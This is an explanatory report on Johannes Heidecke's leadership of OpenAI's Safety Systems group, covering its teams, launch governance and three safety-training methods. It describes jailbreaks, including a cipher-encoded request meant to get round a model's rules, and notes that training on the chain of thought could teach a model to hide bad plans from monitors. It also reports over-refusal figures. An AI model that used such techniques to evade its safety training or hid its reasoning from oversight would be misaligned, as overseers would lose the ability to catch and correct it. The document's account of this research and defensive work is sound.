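# Johannes Heidecke as head of Safety Systems at OpenAI, 2024–2026

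## Who Johannes Heidecke is and how the Safety Systems group began

Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, from late 2024 until July 2026. Safety Systems trains, tests and safeguards models so that the company can release them. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and later succeeded Lilian Weng as head of the group, according to the Wired article that broke the news of his exit, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026). He announced his departure to staff in the week that OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6, after a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a research vice president.

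People disagree about how to judge his time in the post. During those months, OpenAI tested its models for severe risks and published results, but it also had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The arguments over particular launches reflect a deeper one about where safety staff belong in the company, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wants them inside research so that they can influence a model from the start. Critics reply that this gives a safety team less power to delay or block a product.

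### Basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. This lets it answer questions and write code, but does not by itself make it polite, truthful or careful. After this training alone, a model will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would a harmless request.

Developers change that behaviour by training from feedback. People grade or compare the model's answers, a second model usually learns to predict those grades, and the developers adjust the language model to make its answers score higher. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline or limit harmful help without refusing harmless requests. The model learns whatever the graders reward, and graders can reward the wrong thing. If they mark down every answer that mentions killing, the model may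 refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer, a mistake called over-refusal.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, shortly before Heidecke took over. The written reasoning, also known as the chain of thought, matters for safety because a person or a monitoring program can read it and may catch a bad plan before the model acts. However, it may not reflect everything that drives the answer. OpenAI's *Research and releases* includes a study of how training and architecture affect the chain of thought's usefulness for oversight.

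Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose before release to find out what harmful behaviour a determined user could draw from it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI thanked about forty outside testers by name and noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its release plans. OpenAI also conceded that training had made bad behaviour harder to elicit but not impossible, since "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safety training, still worked. It concluded that it also needed to watch for abuse after release and to improve its models quickly when it found some. This is a good reason for a company to have one group handle both the training and the safeguards around it.

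A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, giving test results and known problems. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) dates from just before Heidecke's promotion. GPT-4o could listen and speak, so OpenAI's testers converted their existing written test requests to speech and had an automatic classifier grade a transcript of each spoken reply. They reported two main scores, the share of replies that were not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

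| | Replies not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o then in use, text | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| New GPT-4o, text | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| New GPT-4o, speech | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The two scores must be read together, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for safety and zero for helpfulness. The new text version refused roughly one harmless request in nine, slightly more than the version it was to replace. Both the test requests and the grader were OpenAI's own, and a score of 0.99 on a fixed set of requests does not show how often the model would err on the millions of different things the public asks.

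The card also covers work by outsiders. OpenAI credited more than ninety individual red teamers and three organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work an AI system can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. METR's sample tasks ranged from converting a data file, which takes a human expert 5 to 55 minutes, to training a program to classify monkey calls, which takes an expert about 945 minutes. The credits also include Weng, Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain. OpenAI handed the safety teams to Glaese and Jain in July 2026.

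### Heidecke's work before the post

One of Heidecke's early papers at OpenAI, *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), has little to do with safety. He and Weng were among its 25 authors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage of text, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The team trained its models without human labels, using pairs of passages that appeared next to each other on the internet. Within each batch, the model scored the first passage of every pair against the second passage of every pair, and training raised the scores of the true pairs relative to the mismatched ones. On a standard search test over four million documents, the models beat the best earlier method without labels by 23.4% in relative terms.

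A year later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. The credits of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* list Heidecke as "Refusals & model safety co-lead", a role he shared with Chong Zhang. The refusals team worked on when the model should decline a request and when it should help. The credits also list him under the main training runs, safety and policy evaluations, in-house adversarial testing, and the system card. They don't show how much each person did, but they do show that Heidecke had worked on most of the steps between training a model and publishing its safety report well before he ran Safety Systems.

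The Next Web reports that Heidecke also worked at OpenAI on tests for dangerous capabilities and on rule-based rewards, which grade a model's answers against written rules instead of relying on human graders for each one. So he came to the post with practical experience in safety training. His background was closer to releasing products than to the long-term problem of controlling machines more intelligent than people, which OpenAI had given to a different team.

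### The division of 2023 and Weng's group

When OpenAI built GPT-4, no single group did this work. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists refusals and model safety under reinforcement learning and alignment, safety evaluations and the system card under evaluation, and usage policy and monitoring under deployment. The deployment section credits Weng as applied research lead and also includes Dave Willner, who ran trust and safety, the division that deals with abuse of a company's products.

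Willner stepped down in July 2023. OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, a copy of a brief that The Verge ran in December 2023. Safety Systems took on the safe release of advanced models and, eventually, of artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Superalignment would work out how to keep AI smarter than humans in line with human aims. Preparedness would assess models for severe risks.

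OpenAI formally divided these teams by how far ahead each looked, but their work overlapped. Safety Systems' remit covered future AGI as well as current products, and a test for severe risks is of little use unless somebody turns its result into safeguards before a launch. This overlap makes OpenAI's later decisions to merge and move the teams easier to understand.

Weng, who ran Safety Systems, had joined OpenAI in 2018 after working as a data scientist and software engineer at companies including Facebook and Dropbox, according to Business Insider's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. OpenAI's recruitment notice *Research Engineer, Safety Engineering* presents Safety Systems as a continuation of the company's "practical alignment work and applied safety efforts", with the task of making models safe, robust and reliable in real use. Another OpenAI notice describes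 a research team within the group that develops ways to detect and reduce both misuse by people and misalignment, meaning a model acting against the aims of its developers or users. Job advertisements are written to attract applicants and are poor evidence of results, but these are good enough evidence that OpenAI wanted the group to do both research and product work.

OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, in July 2024, and Weng took over the team. Business Insider described the change as part of an effort to bring safety research together under her and expected her influence to grow. The newsletter Obsolete, in *End of an Era*, wrote instead that OpenAI had in effect deprioritised Madry's safety work by giving it to another team. Neither gives staffing figures or test counts from before and after the move, so its effect on the work is uncertain. The move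 meant that the separation of 2023 had already begun to break down before Heidecke took charge.

### The teams that closed in 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, promising it 20% of the company's computing power and giving it four years to solve its problem. The team's two leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). The team never received the promised computing power, according to reporting that Obsolete cites.

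In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that had advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, saying that neither was ready and that no other leading laboratory was either. He thought OpenAI's leadership would not find this controversial. According to his farewell message, which Obsolete printed in full, the team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, the remaining staff went to various other teams, and some projects passed to Mission Alignment, a team that the researcher Joshua Achiam was then building.

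It is unclear how much of the dissolved teams' research survived. TechYes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that other teams do some of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left. He was estimating from outside the company, and his figure covers people working on long-range risk across OpenAI, not the staff of Safety Systems. If he was roughly right, OpenAI had lost nearly half the people best placed to continue the research before AGI Readiness closed.

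Safety Systems survived all this. Heidecke therefore took over the group whose work OpenAI needed to ship a model, when the teams focused on longer-term safety had disbanded or dispersed.

### When he took over

Press accounts of Heidecke's departure credit him with "two years as head of safety systems", which would mean he started in the summer of 2024. Zeff's article suggests a later date. According to the article, Heidecke took over in 2024 after Weng left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, and Weng did not resign until November 2024. If the article is right about the year and the order, Heidecke started between mid-November and the end of December, and had held the post for 18 to 20 months when Wired reported his exit on 10 July 2026.

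The longer figure could be right if Heidecke was already running the group under Weng before she left. Her title at the end was vice president of research and safety, as Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* confirms, and that is a wider job than head of Safety Systems. He may have run the group for some months, perhaps from about the time she took on the Preparedness team. Such an arrangement would be common enough, but this is a guess, and it does not fit Wired's sequence. The Singapore Conference on AI listed him as head of Safety Systems on 26 April 2025, so he had the title by then, but the listing does not show which month he started.

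Heidecke probably became head of Safety Systems in late 2024, and the date affects who gets credit or blame for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1, and the tests OpenAI ran before launching them, date from Weng's time as head, although Heidecke was already a senior member of the safety staff. He was head when OpenAI launched its models from the start of 2025 until July 2026.

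## What the group was responsible for and whom it answered to

As head of Safety Systems, Heidecke managed teams whose work ranged from a model's early training to its use by the public. OpenAI's job postings are the best guide to these teams, because they name each one and list the work new staff would do. Most are undated, so they show that a team existed at some time in these years, but not how the whole group looked in a given month.

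The group's general responsibilities seem to have changed little when Heidecke took over. By April 2024, when Weng was still in charge, OpenAI was telling applicants that Safety Systems worked to ensure its best models "can be safely deployed to the real world". OpenAI's *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training* uses the same words.

### The teams and their tasks

The robustness and safety training team worked on how models respond to risky requests. Its researchers wanted models to follow detailed safety rules, even under attack, without becoming less useful. One method was adversarial training, in which researchers collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. OpenAI expected the team to build successful methods into its main training runs so that the results would reach its products.

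Pretraining safety began earlier, while a model was learning to predict text. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* described a team that would look for unsafe behaviour as it first emerged, without waiting for a full training run to finish. One task was to choose training data so that the model would need less correction later. For example, a researcher might remove detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus before the model could learn them. The team worked with OpenAI's training staff, so at least part of Safety Systems was involved with models long before launch.

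The model policy team defined what counted as a good answer so that models could be trained to give one. OpenAI advertised for staff to write taxonomies, which sort risky requests by type, and policies for how a model should treat those requests. On self-harm, for instance, they would have to distinguish a novelist's question from that of a person in danger. The taxonomies also guided the collection of training data and the monitoring of models. OpenAI named catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety among the team's main subjects, and wanted the new hire to lead the company in prioritizing safety work before each launch.

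The Preparedness team dealt with severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. OpenAI's job listing *Data Scientist, Preparedness* described the team as an important part of Safety Systems. The data scientist would study classifiers, programs that sort requests into dangerous and harmless, and look for two kinds of mistake: blocking a harmless request, such as a student's question about how viruses spread, and the more serious one of letting through a request for help with a weapon. OpenAI also sought a threat modeller (*Threat Modeler, Preparedness*) to work out how a person misusing a model, or a model out of human control, could cause a disaster, so that colleagues could check that their tests covered each route.

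Safety engineering built tools for the rest of the group. According to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*, policy writers would use them to label data and review cases in which a model had answered badly. OpenAI wanted to fix faults sooner after finding them, particularly in mental health. Program managers coordinated the work. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering* describes a job bringing the group's research into ChatGPT and the API, the service through which other companies use its models, and planning the team's computing power.

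### Kolter's list of safety groups

Zico Kolter gave a different account when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. According to TechYes, he listed OpenAI's safety groups separately. Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, Preparedness dealt with the Preparedness Framework, and an alignment team helped train models in line with human values. Model policy developed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and other teams carried out investigations. About 200 people worked on safety in all. The Information put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500 in March 2026, so these groups would be a little over 4% of the company.

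Most of the evidence indicates that Preparedness and model policy were part of Safety Systems. If they were separate, Heidecke's job was much smaller than the recruitment notices imply. OpenAI listed the post of head of Preparedness under Safety Systems in December 2025. Late that year, a company spokesperson said the model policy team would report directly to Heidecke for the time being, according to Wired's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. Kolter was probably describing kinds of work to a court, and using "safety systems" for the staff who build and test guardrails rather than for everyone under Heidecke. OpenAI has also grouped its staff in more than one way. Its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) divides them into a preparedness team, safety and alignment research teams, and platform safety teams, and does not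 mention Safety Systems.

It is also possible that OpenAI had moved Preparedness out of the group by the time Kolter testified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists the head of Safety Systems and the head of Preparedness separately among the people who may propose changes to it, though one could still have reported to the other. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied in August 2026 that it had disbanded Preparedness and told The Next Web that the leaders of Preparedness research reported to Heidecke's successor.

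On either reading, 200 is too high a figure for Safety Systems alone, because it includes the alignment team.

### What lay outside the group

Mia Glaese led alignment research. According to Zeff, she was already vice president of research and head of alignment before the July 2026 reorganisation. The division of work between her staff and Heidecke's was unclear. OpenAI told applicants for a safety research post that they would make its systems "safer, more aligned and more robust" and work with "related alignment teams". Preparedness staff also had to forecast how a model might escape human control, a central concern of alignment research.

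Mission Alignment was a team of seven under Joshua Achiam. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, and the team's task was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, but seven people with such a broad task could hardly have continued that team's research. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

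Security also had its own head. When OpenAI set up a safety committee of its board in May 2024, it listed Matt Knight as head of security and Weng as head of Safety Systems. Security staff's work includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals, so this work directly affects safety. OpenAI's rules require strong security for its most capable models, so Heidecke's group could not meet all the conditions for a release alone.

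Other teams also seem to have done some of the work that affected ordinary users. Platform safety teams set the rules for customers, watched for abuse and took action against offenders. The model behavior group worked on ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Wired reports that its leader, Joanne Jang, left that role in August 2025 and that OpenAI moved the remaining staff under Max Schwarzer, who led post-training. So people who did not report to Heidecke shared responsibility with his group for how ChatGPT responded to users.

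Because the group's boundaries are uncertain, it is easy to give Heidecke credit or blame for other people's work. The safest rule is to attribute work to Safety Systems only if OpenAI's own page does so, if Heidecke is an author, or if it came from a team documented as reporting to him, and to attribute everything else to OpenAI as a whole. By this rule, the group was responsible for the Preparedness team's tests and model policy's work on distressed users, but not for an alignment paper merely because it is about safety.

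### From training to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated on 15 April 2025, a few months after Heidecke took over, sets out how the company approves a model. Before releasing a new flagship model, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. They test a version that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get from the model by evading its safety training. For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a risk threshold. It treats the results as the minimum the model can do, since people often find ways to get more from a model after release.

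The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that advises OpenAI's leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts.

Staff also prepare a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. It lists the ways the model could contribute to a disaster, the protections against each, evidence of how well those protections work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants the committee's requests for further action to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

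The chief executive or a person he designates makes the decision. Whoever decides can accept the remaining risk and can act without the committee, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Only the board is above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had already given that board committee authority to delay a release and named Kolter as its chair. The other members announced were Quora head Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman.

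This procedure covers only severe harm. By the framework's definition, that means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under these rules, the Safety Advisory Group would not review a model for a tendency to flatter users or give a troubled teenager bad advice.

OpenAI had a broader launch review for other risks. In a job notice titled *Program Manager, Safety*, OpenAI sought someone within Safety Systems to keep tables of each release's risks, the measures against them, the monitoring plans and the points where a decision was needed. OpenAI did not specify in the notice who would make those decisions.

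### Whether Heidecke could stop a launch

Heidecke had no formal power to stop a launch. In the framework, OpenAI asks the Safety Advisory Group to oversee the rules in partnership with "the safety organization leader", almost certainly the head of Safety Systems, but does not give that person a veto.

Heidecke may have been a member of the committee, but the framework does not list the members. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it in April 2025, according to the newsletter Obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that she was in effect running all the governance work, including deciding which safeguards were necessary. OpenAI's leaders appoint the chair and members for one-year terms, so they could replace a committee they found inconvenient.

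Heidecke also had no seat on the Safety and Security Committee. His predecessor, Weng, had been one of its original members, along with Altman and several other senior staff, but OpenAI had made it an independent committee of the board by the time Heidecke took over. The change made the committee less dependent on the people whose work it judged, but it also left the head of Safety Systems off the committee best placed to challenge the chief executive. Company leaders were to brief the directors on test results. OpenAI also promised the directors regular contact with its safety and security teams, so Heidecke or a colleague could have raised an objection that way.

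In practice, most of Heidecke's influence must have come from the evidence his teams produced. They ran tests and built safeguards, and OpenAI had promised to publish its results for major launches, along with its reasons for going ahead. A chief executive who ignored a bad report would have had to defend that choice to the board and perhaps in public. That would considerably strengthen a head of safety's arguments, but he would still need to persuade someone else to delay the product.

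### Who led Preparedness and model policy

The team that tested for the gravest risks had a dedicated head for only part of Heidecke's tenure.

| Period | Head of Preparedness |
|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | Aleksander Madry |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| About March 2025 to at least December 2025 | No dedicated head |
| After the vacancy of December 2025 | Dylan Scandinaro |

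When Madry moved to work on AI reasoning, Candela took over the team and Tejal Patwardhan began managing it day to day, according to Obsolete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) lists both Candela and Weng as overseeing the work after Madry. Candela probably ran the team, while Weng was responsible for it as part of her wider job.

Candela gave up the post in about March 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team, and later led OpenAI's recruiting. The company told Obsolete that it had spread Preparedness work across several teams. OpenAI kept testing models, but for at least nine months, during which it launched GPT-5, nobody below Heidecke seems to have been in charge of the whole programme.

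Altman advertised for a head of preparedness on 27 December 2025 and warned that it would be "a stressful job", as Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (2025). In *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares to someone who would lead "a small, high-impact team" and take direct responsibility for tests, threat models and safeguards as a single programme. This suggests that OpenAI no longer thought spreading the work over several teams was enough. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Altman said that he and Scandinaro would make changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it".

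The model policy team lost its head, Andrea Vallone, at about the same time. Vallone, who led the team's research on users in distress, told colleagues in late 2025 that she would leave at the end of the year. Wired reported that OpenAI was looking for a replacement, but it is unclear who took over. Around the turn of 2026, Heidecke therefore seems to have had no permanent head for either the team responsible for catastrophic risks or the one responsible for rules on ChatGPT's most sensitive conversations.

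### Heidecke's own superiors

Altman oversaw the safety teams until March 2026. That month, The Information reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that he had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on supply chains, raising capital and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". The phrase "direct oversight" suggests that Heidecke had reported to Altman, although he may have done so through another executive. It is unclear when Altman's oversight began.

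Safety then went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. These names come from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a second-hand and openly critical account of The Information's report that would be weak evidence alone. Later events support the part about Chen. He wrote the memo that reorganised the safety teams in July 2026 and gave the company's statement on Heidecke's exit, as Zeff reports.

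Altman's decision may also have changed who approved launches, since the chief executive can designate someone else to make the final choice. It is unclear from either account whether he did. If Chen, the head of research, did take over safety in March, Heidecke's group had been under him for about three months before the July reorganisation put Glaese between Chen and the head of Safety Systems. In that case, OpenAI had already brought safety under research while Heidecke was still in the post.

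## Research on training models to handle risky requests

Heidecke's teams had to train models to withhold dangerous help without refusing the many harmless requests. OpenAI published three methods for doing this in 2024 and 2025: rule-based rewards, deliberative alignment and safe-completions.

Heidecke was the third of ten authors on the rule-based rewards paper and the thirteenth of fifteen on the deliberative alignment paper. Little of the work on either was done during his time as head. The rule-based rewards paper dates from November 2024, the month Weng resigned, and she is its last author. OpenAI published the deliberative alignment paper on 20 December 2024, about five weeks after the earliest date he could have succeeded her, and had already used the method to train o1. The safe-completions paper came out in August 2025, well into his tenure, but he was not an author and is named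 only in the acknowledgements, with 27 other colleagues. That work is best credited to OpenAI as a whole, though one of its authors, Andrea Vallone, led the model policy team within Safety Systems and had worked on both earlier papers.

Researchers call a request dual-use when it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT which cleaning products must never be mixed. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to avoid an accident, and many bleach labels already warn against mixing bleach with ammonia or acids. But the same facts could help someone who wanted to make a poisonous gas.

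### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI developed rule-based rewards after having problems with human graders. In an example from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), some people ranking answers to requests about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. To correct a preference like this, a company often has to relabel its data or collect more, which is slow and expensive.

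The researchers instead wrote down what a good answer looks like and had a language model check for it. They began with two policies. The content policy sorts requests into types within four subjects: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy sets how a model should respond to each type. A model should comply with harmless requests, refuse requests for criminal advice briefly and without a lecture, and decline requests for methods of self-harm with sympathy.

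They then broke each kind of response into short true-or-false statements, which they called propositions. Examples are that the answer contains an apology, that it refuses, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it provides at least part of what the user wanted. The ideal answer to a request for criminal advice apologises and refuses without criticising, while the ideal answer to a harmless request complies.

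A separate language model, the grader, reads the request and the answer and replies yes or no to each proposition. The probability it assigns to "yes" is used as the score. The researchers used narrow questions because they had found that models judge these more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The grader still had to be large. On 518 answers hand-labelled by the researchers, the smallest grader judged 44% of propositions correctly, no better than guessing, and the largest 94%.

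Training then adds the weighted scores to the ordinary reward:

total reward = ordinary reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is one of the grader's scores, and each w is the weight on that score. A positive weight encourages a feature of the answer, and a negative weight discourages it. A few of the scores combine several propositions into an overall class, such as "ideal". The ordinary reward comes from a model that has learned only which answers people find helpful.

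To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each request. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the forbidden material. A program then adjusted the weights so that the total reward put the answers in the right order. For any pair, the error it tried to reduce was

max(0, 1 + reward of the worse answer − reward of the better answer)

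which falls to zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Because there are only about twenty weights for each kind of response, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The cleaning question should count as harmless under the behaviour policy. In an example with invented figures but the method's own arithmetic, complying has a weight of +2 and refusing has a weight of −3. A clear answer with an ordinary reward of 1, a complying score of 0.9 and a refusing score of 0.1 earns 1 + 1.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. A refusal with an ordinary reward of 0.5, a complying score of 0.1 and a refusing score of 0.9 earns 0.5 + 0.2 − 2.7 = −2. Training would therefore push the model strongly towards answering.

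This depends on the question having been labelled correctly. If a program had labelled it as criminal advice, a different set of weights would have rewarded the refusal. This was a weakness, since human labellers agreed with only 85% of the automatic labels that marked a request as harmless.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from data about helpfulness, another also learned from human graders who had spent months labelling similar safety requests, and the third used rule-based rewards in place of the human graders. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

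| Training | Answers not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards removed most of the over-refusal that human feedback had caused, and the model did about as well as the others on general ability tests. But the model trained with human safety data was safer. In a separate test on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it avoided forbidden material 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based model. The rule-based model has the better combined score because that score weights over-refusal and unsafe answers equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for rude jokes, but a company worried about biological weapons might well prefer the model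 that refused too much.

The researchers also had to fix the human data before the comparison. The first model they trained on it refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. The researchers replaced some of the answers with refusals and trained again. They present this as an argument for written rules, which are indeed faster to correct, but it also suggests that more careful human data might have closed some of the remaining gap.

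"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" acknowledges that its method suits behaviour that is easy to describe. A good essay, for example, is hard to reduce to yes-or-no statements. The paper also warns that using a model as the grader reduces human supervision and could magnify the grader's biases.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with rule-based rewards never sees the rules and has to infer them from its scores. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI attributes some of the jailbreaks and over-refusals that persisted after safety training to this indirect learning and to models having to answer immediately. Reasoning models such as o1 had time to work through a request, so OpenAI taught them the text of its safety policies and trained them to apply it in their written reasoning.

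OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not yet trained for safety. It gives the model a risky request and puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer. A grader that also has the policy then rejects poor examples.

Next, OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone, so the model has to supply the policy's content itself. This stage is supervised fine-tuning. A model generates the examples, so OpenAI doesn't need people to write or label them.

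The other stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, the grader scores each answer against the policy, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the grader receives the request and the final answer at this stage but not the model's reasoning. It did receive the reasoning earlier, when selecting examples.

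OpenAI hides the model's chain of thought from the grader during training. If training punished bad plans in the chain of thought, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them, and anyone monitoring it would lose a useful warning. The disadvantage is that the grader can't tell whether the model reached a good answer by applying the policy.

With the cleaning question, the model might infer that the user wants to prevent an accident, apply the policy's permission to give safety information, and answer fully. Under the same policy, it would refuse a user who wanted to fill a neighbour's flat with gas. The correct response no longer depends entirely on a label that another program attached to the request.

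Reasoning also helps with disguised requests. In OpenAI's main example, a user writes in a simple cipher and asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police cannot find him. He tells the model not to print the decoded message in its reply. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to get round its rules, and refuses.

OpenAI tested o1 against GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, which OpenAI combined with jailbreaks, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more of the attacks and refused fewer of the harmless requests, although developers usually make a model safer by making it refuse more.

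A very small outside test gave a less favourable result. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (November 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 20 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks and harmless imitations of them. It reports that 17 of o1-preview's answers were not unsafe, compared with 13 of GPT-4o's, but that o1-preview wrongly refused twice and GPT-4o never did. Two refusals are too few to overturn OpenAI's finding, but a model can do well on XSTest's plainly worded requests and still be too cautious when a harmless request resembles an attack.

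OpenAI had a longer-term reason to want a method without human-written answers. As models improve, fewer people know enough to label their answers correctly. The paper's introduction, which the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3* reprints in English, proposes saving human expertise for evaluating the finished model. This makes sense for subjects such as advanced virology, where an ordinary grader couldn't tell a harmless explanation from a dangerous one. Without human-written answers, the quality of the written policy and the automatic grader matters much more.

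### Safe-completions

Deliberative alignment improved the model's decision about whether to help, but the model usually still had to choose between helping fully and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, a later reasoning model, for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when slightly different wording made the purpose look more suspicious. Both requests sought the same information, so a user with bad intentions could get it by making the request sound innocent.

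The new method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes what the model learns in each. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples now show the model responding in three ways. It answers harmless requests directly. If a full answer would be risky, it gives general guidance without the practical details that would enable harm. If even partial help would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why, and suggests an alternative.

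In reinforcement learning, OpenAI now scores how safe and how helpful the answer is, where it had previously rewarded the model for correctly complying or refusing. One reward model gives the answer a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe violation of policy to 1 for full compliance. Another gives a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward, r, is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can score well for helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a useful alternative. This scoring encourages the model to do more than apologise when it cannot give the full answer.

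The cleaning question gets a direct answer under this method, with h and s both close to 1. A harder version would be a user who asks which mixture produces the most gas and how much of each product it needs. He might be writing a safety leaflet or planning to hurt someone. With invented scores, the choices look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe with quantities | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
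| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Which products to keep apart, the danger and what to do after an accident | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model gets the highest reward when it gives the safety information and leaves out the recipe, whatever the user's purpose. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. Rule-based rewards add their terms, so the weights must be chosen well to keep a very helpful but dangerous answer from scoring highest.

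Multiplying the two scores can still favor a less safe answer, however. An answer with a helpfulness score of 1 and a safety score of 0.7 would earn 0.7, more than the careful answer in the table. OpenAI gives such intermediate safety scores to borderline or minor violations, so an answer containing one can still score higher if it is helpful enough. That may be sensible for questions about household chemicals, but it is harder to defend in subjects where small details matter a great deal.

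OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The model had previously refused anything that looked like a request for instructions. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a practical guide. A user who states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, should still get a refusal even if the information he wants is otherwise allowed.

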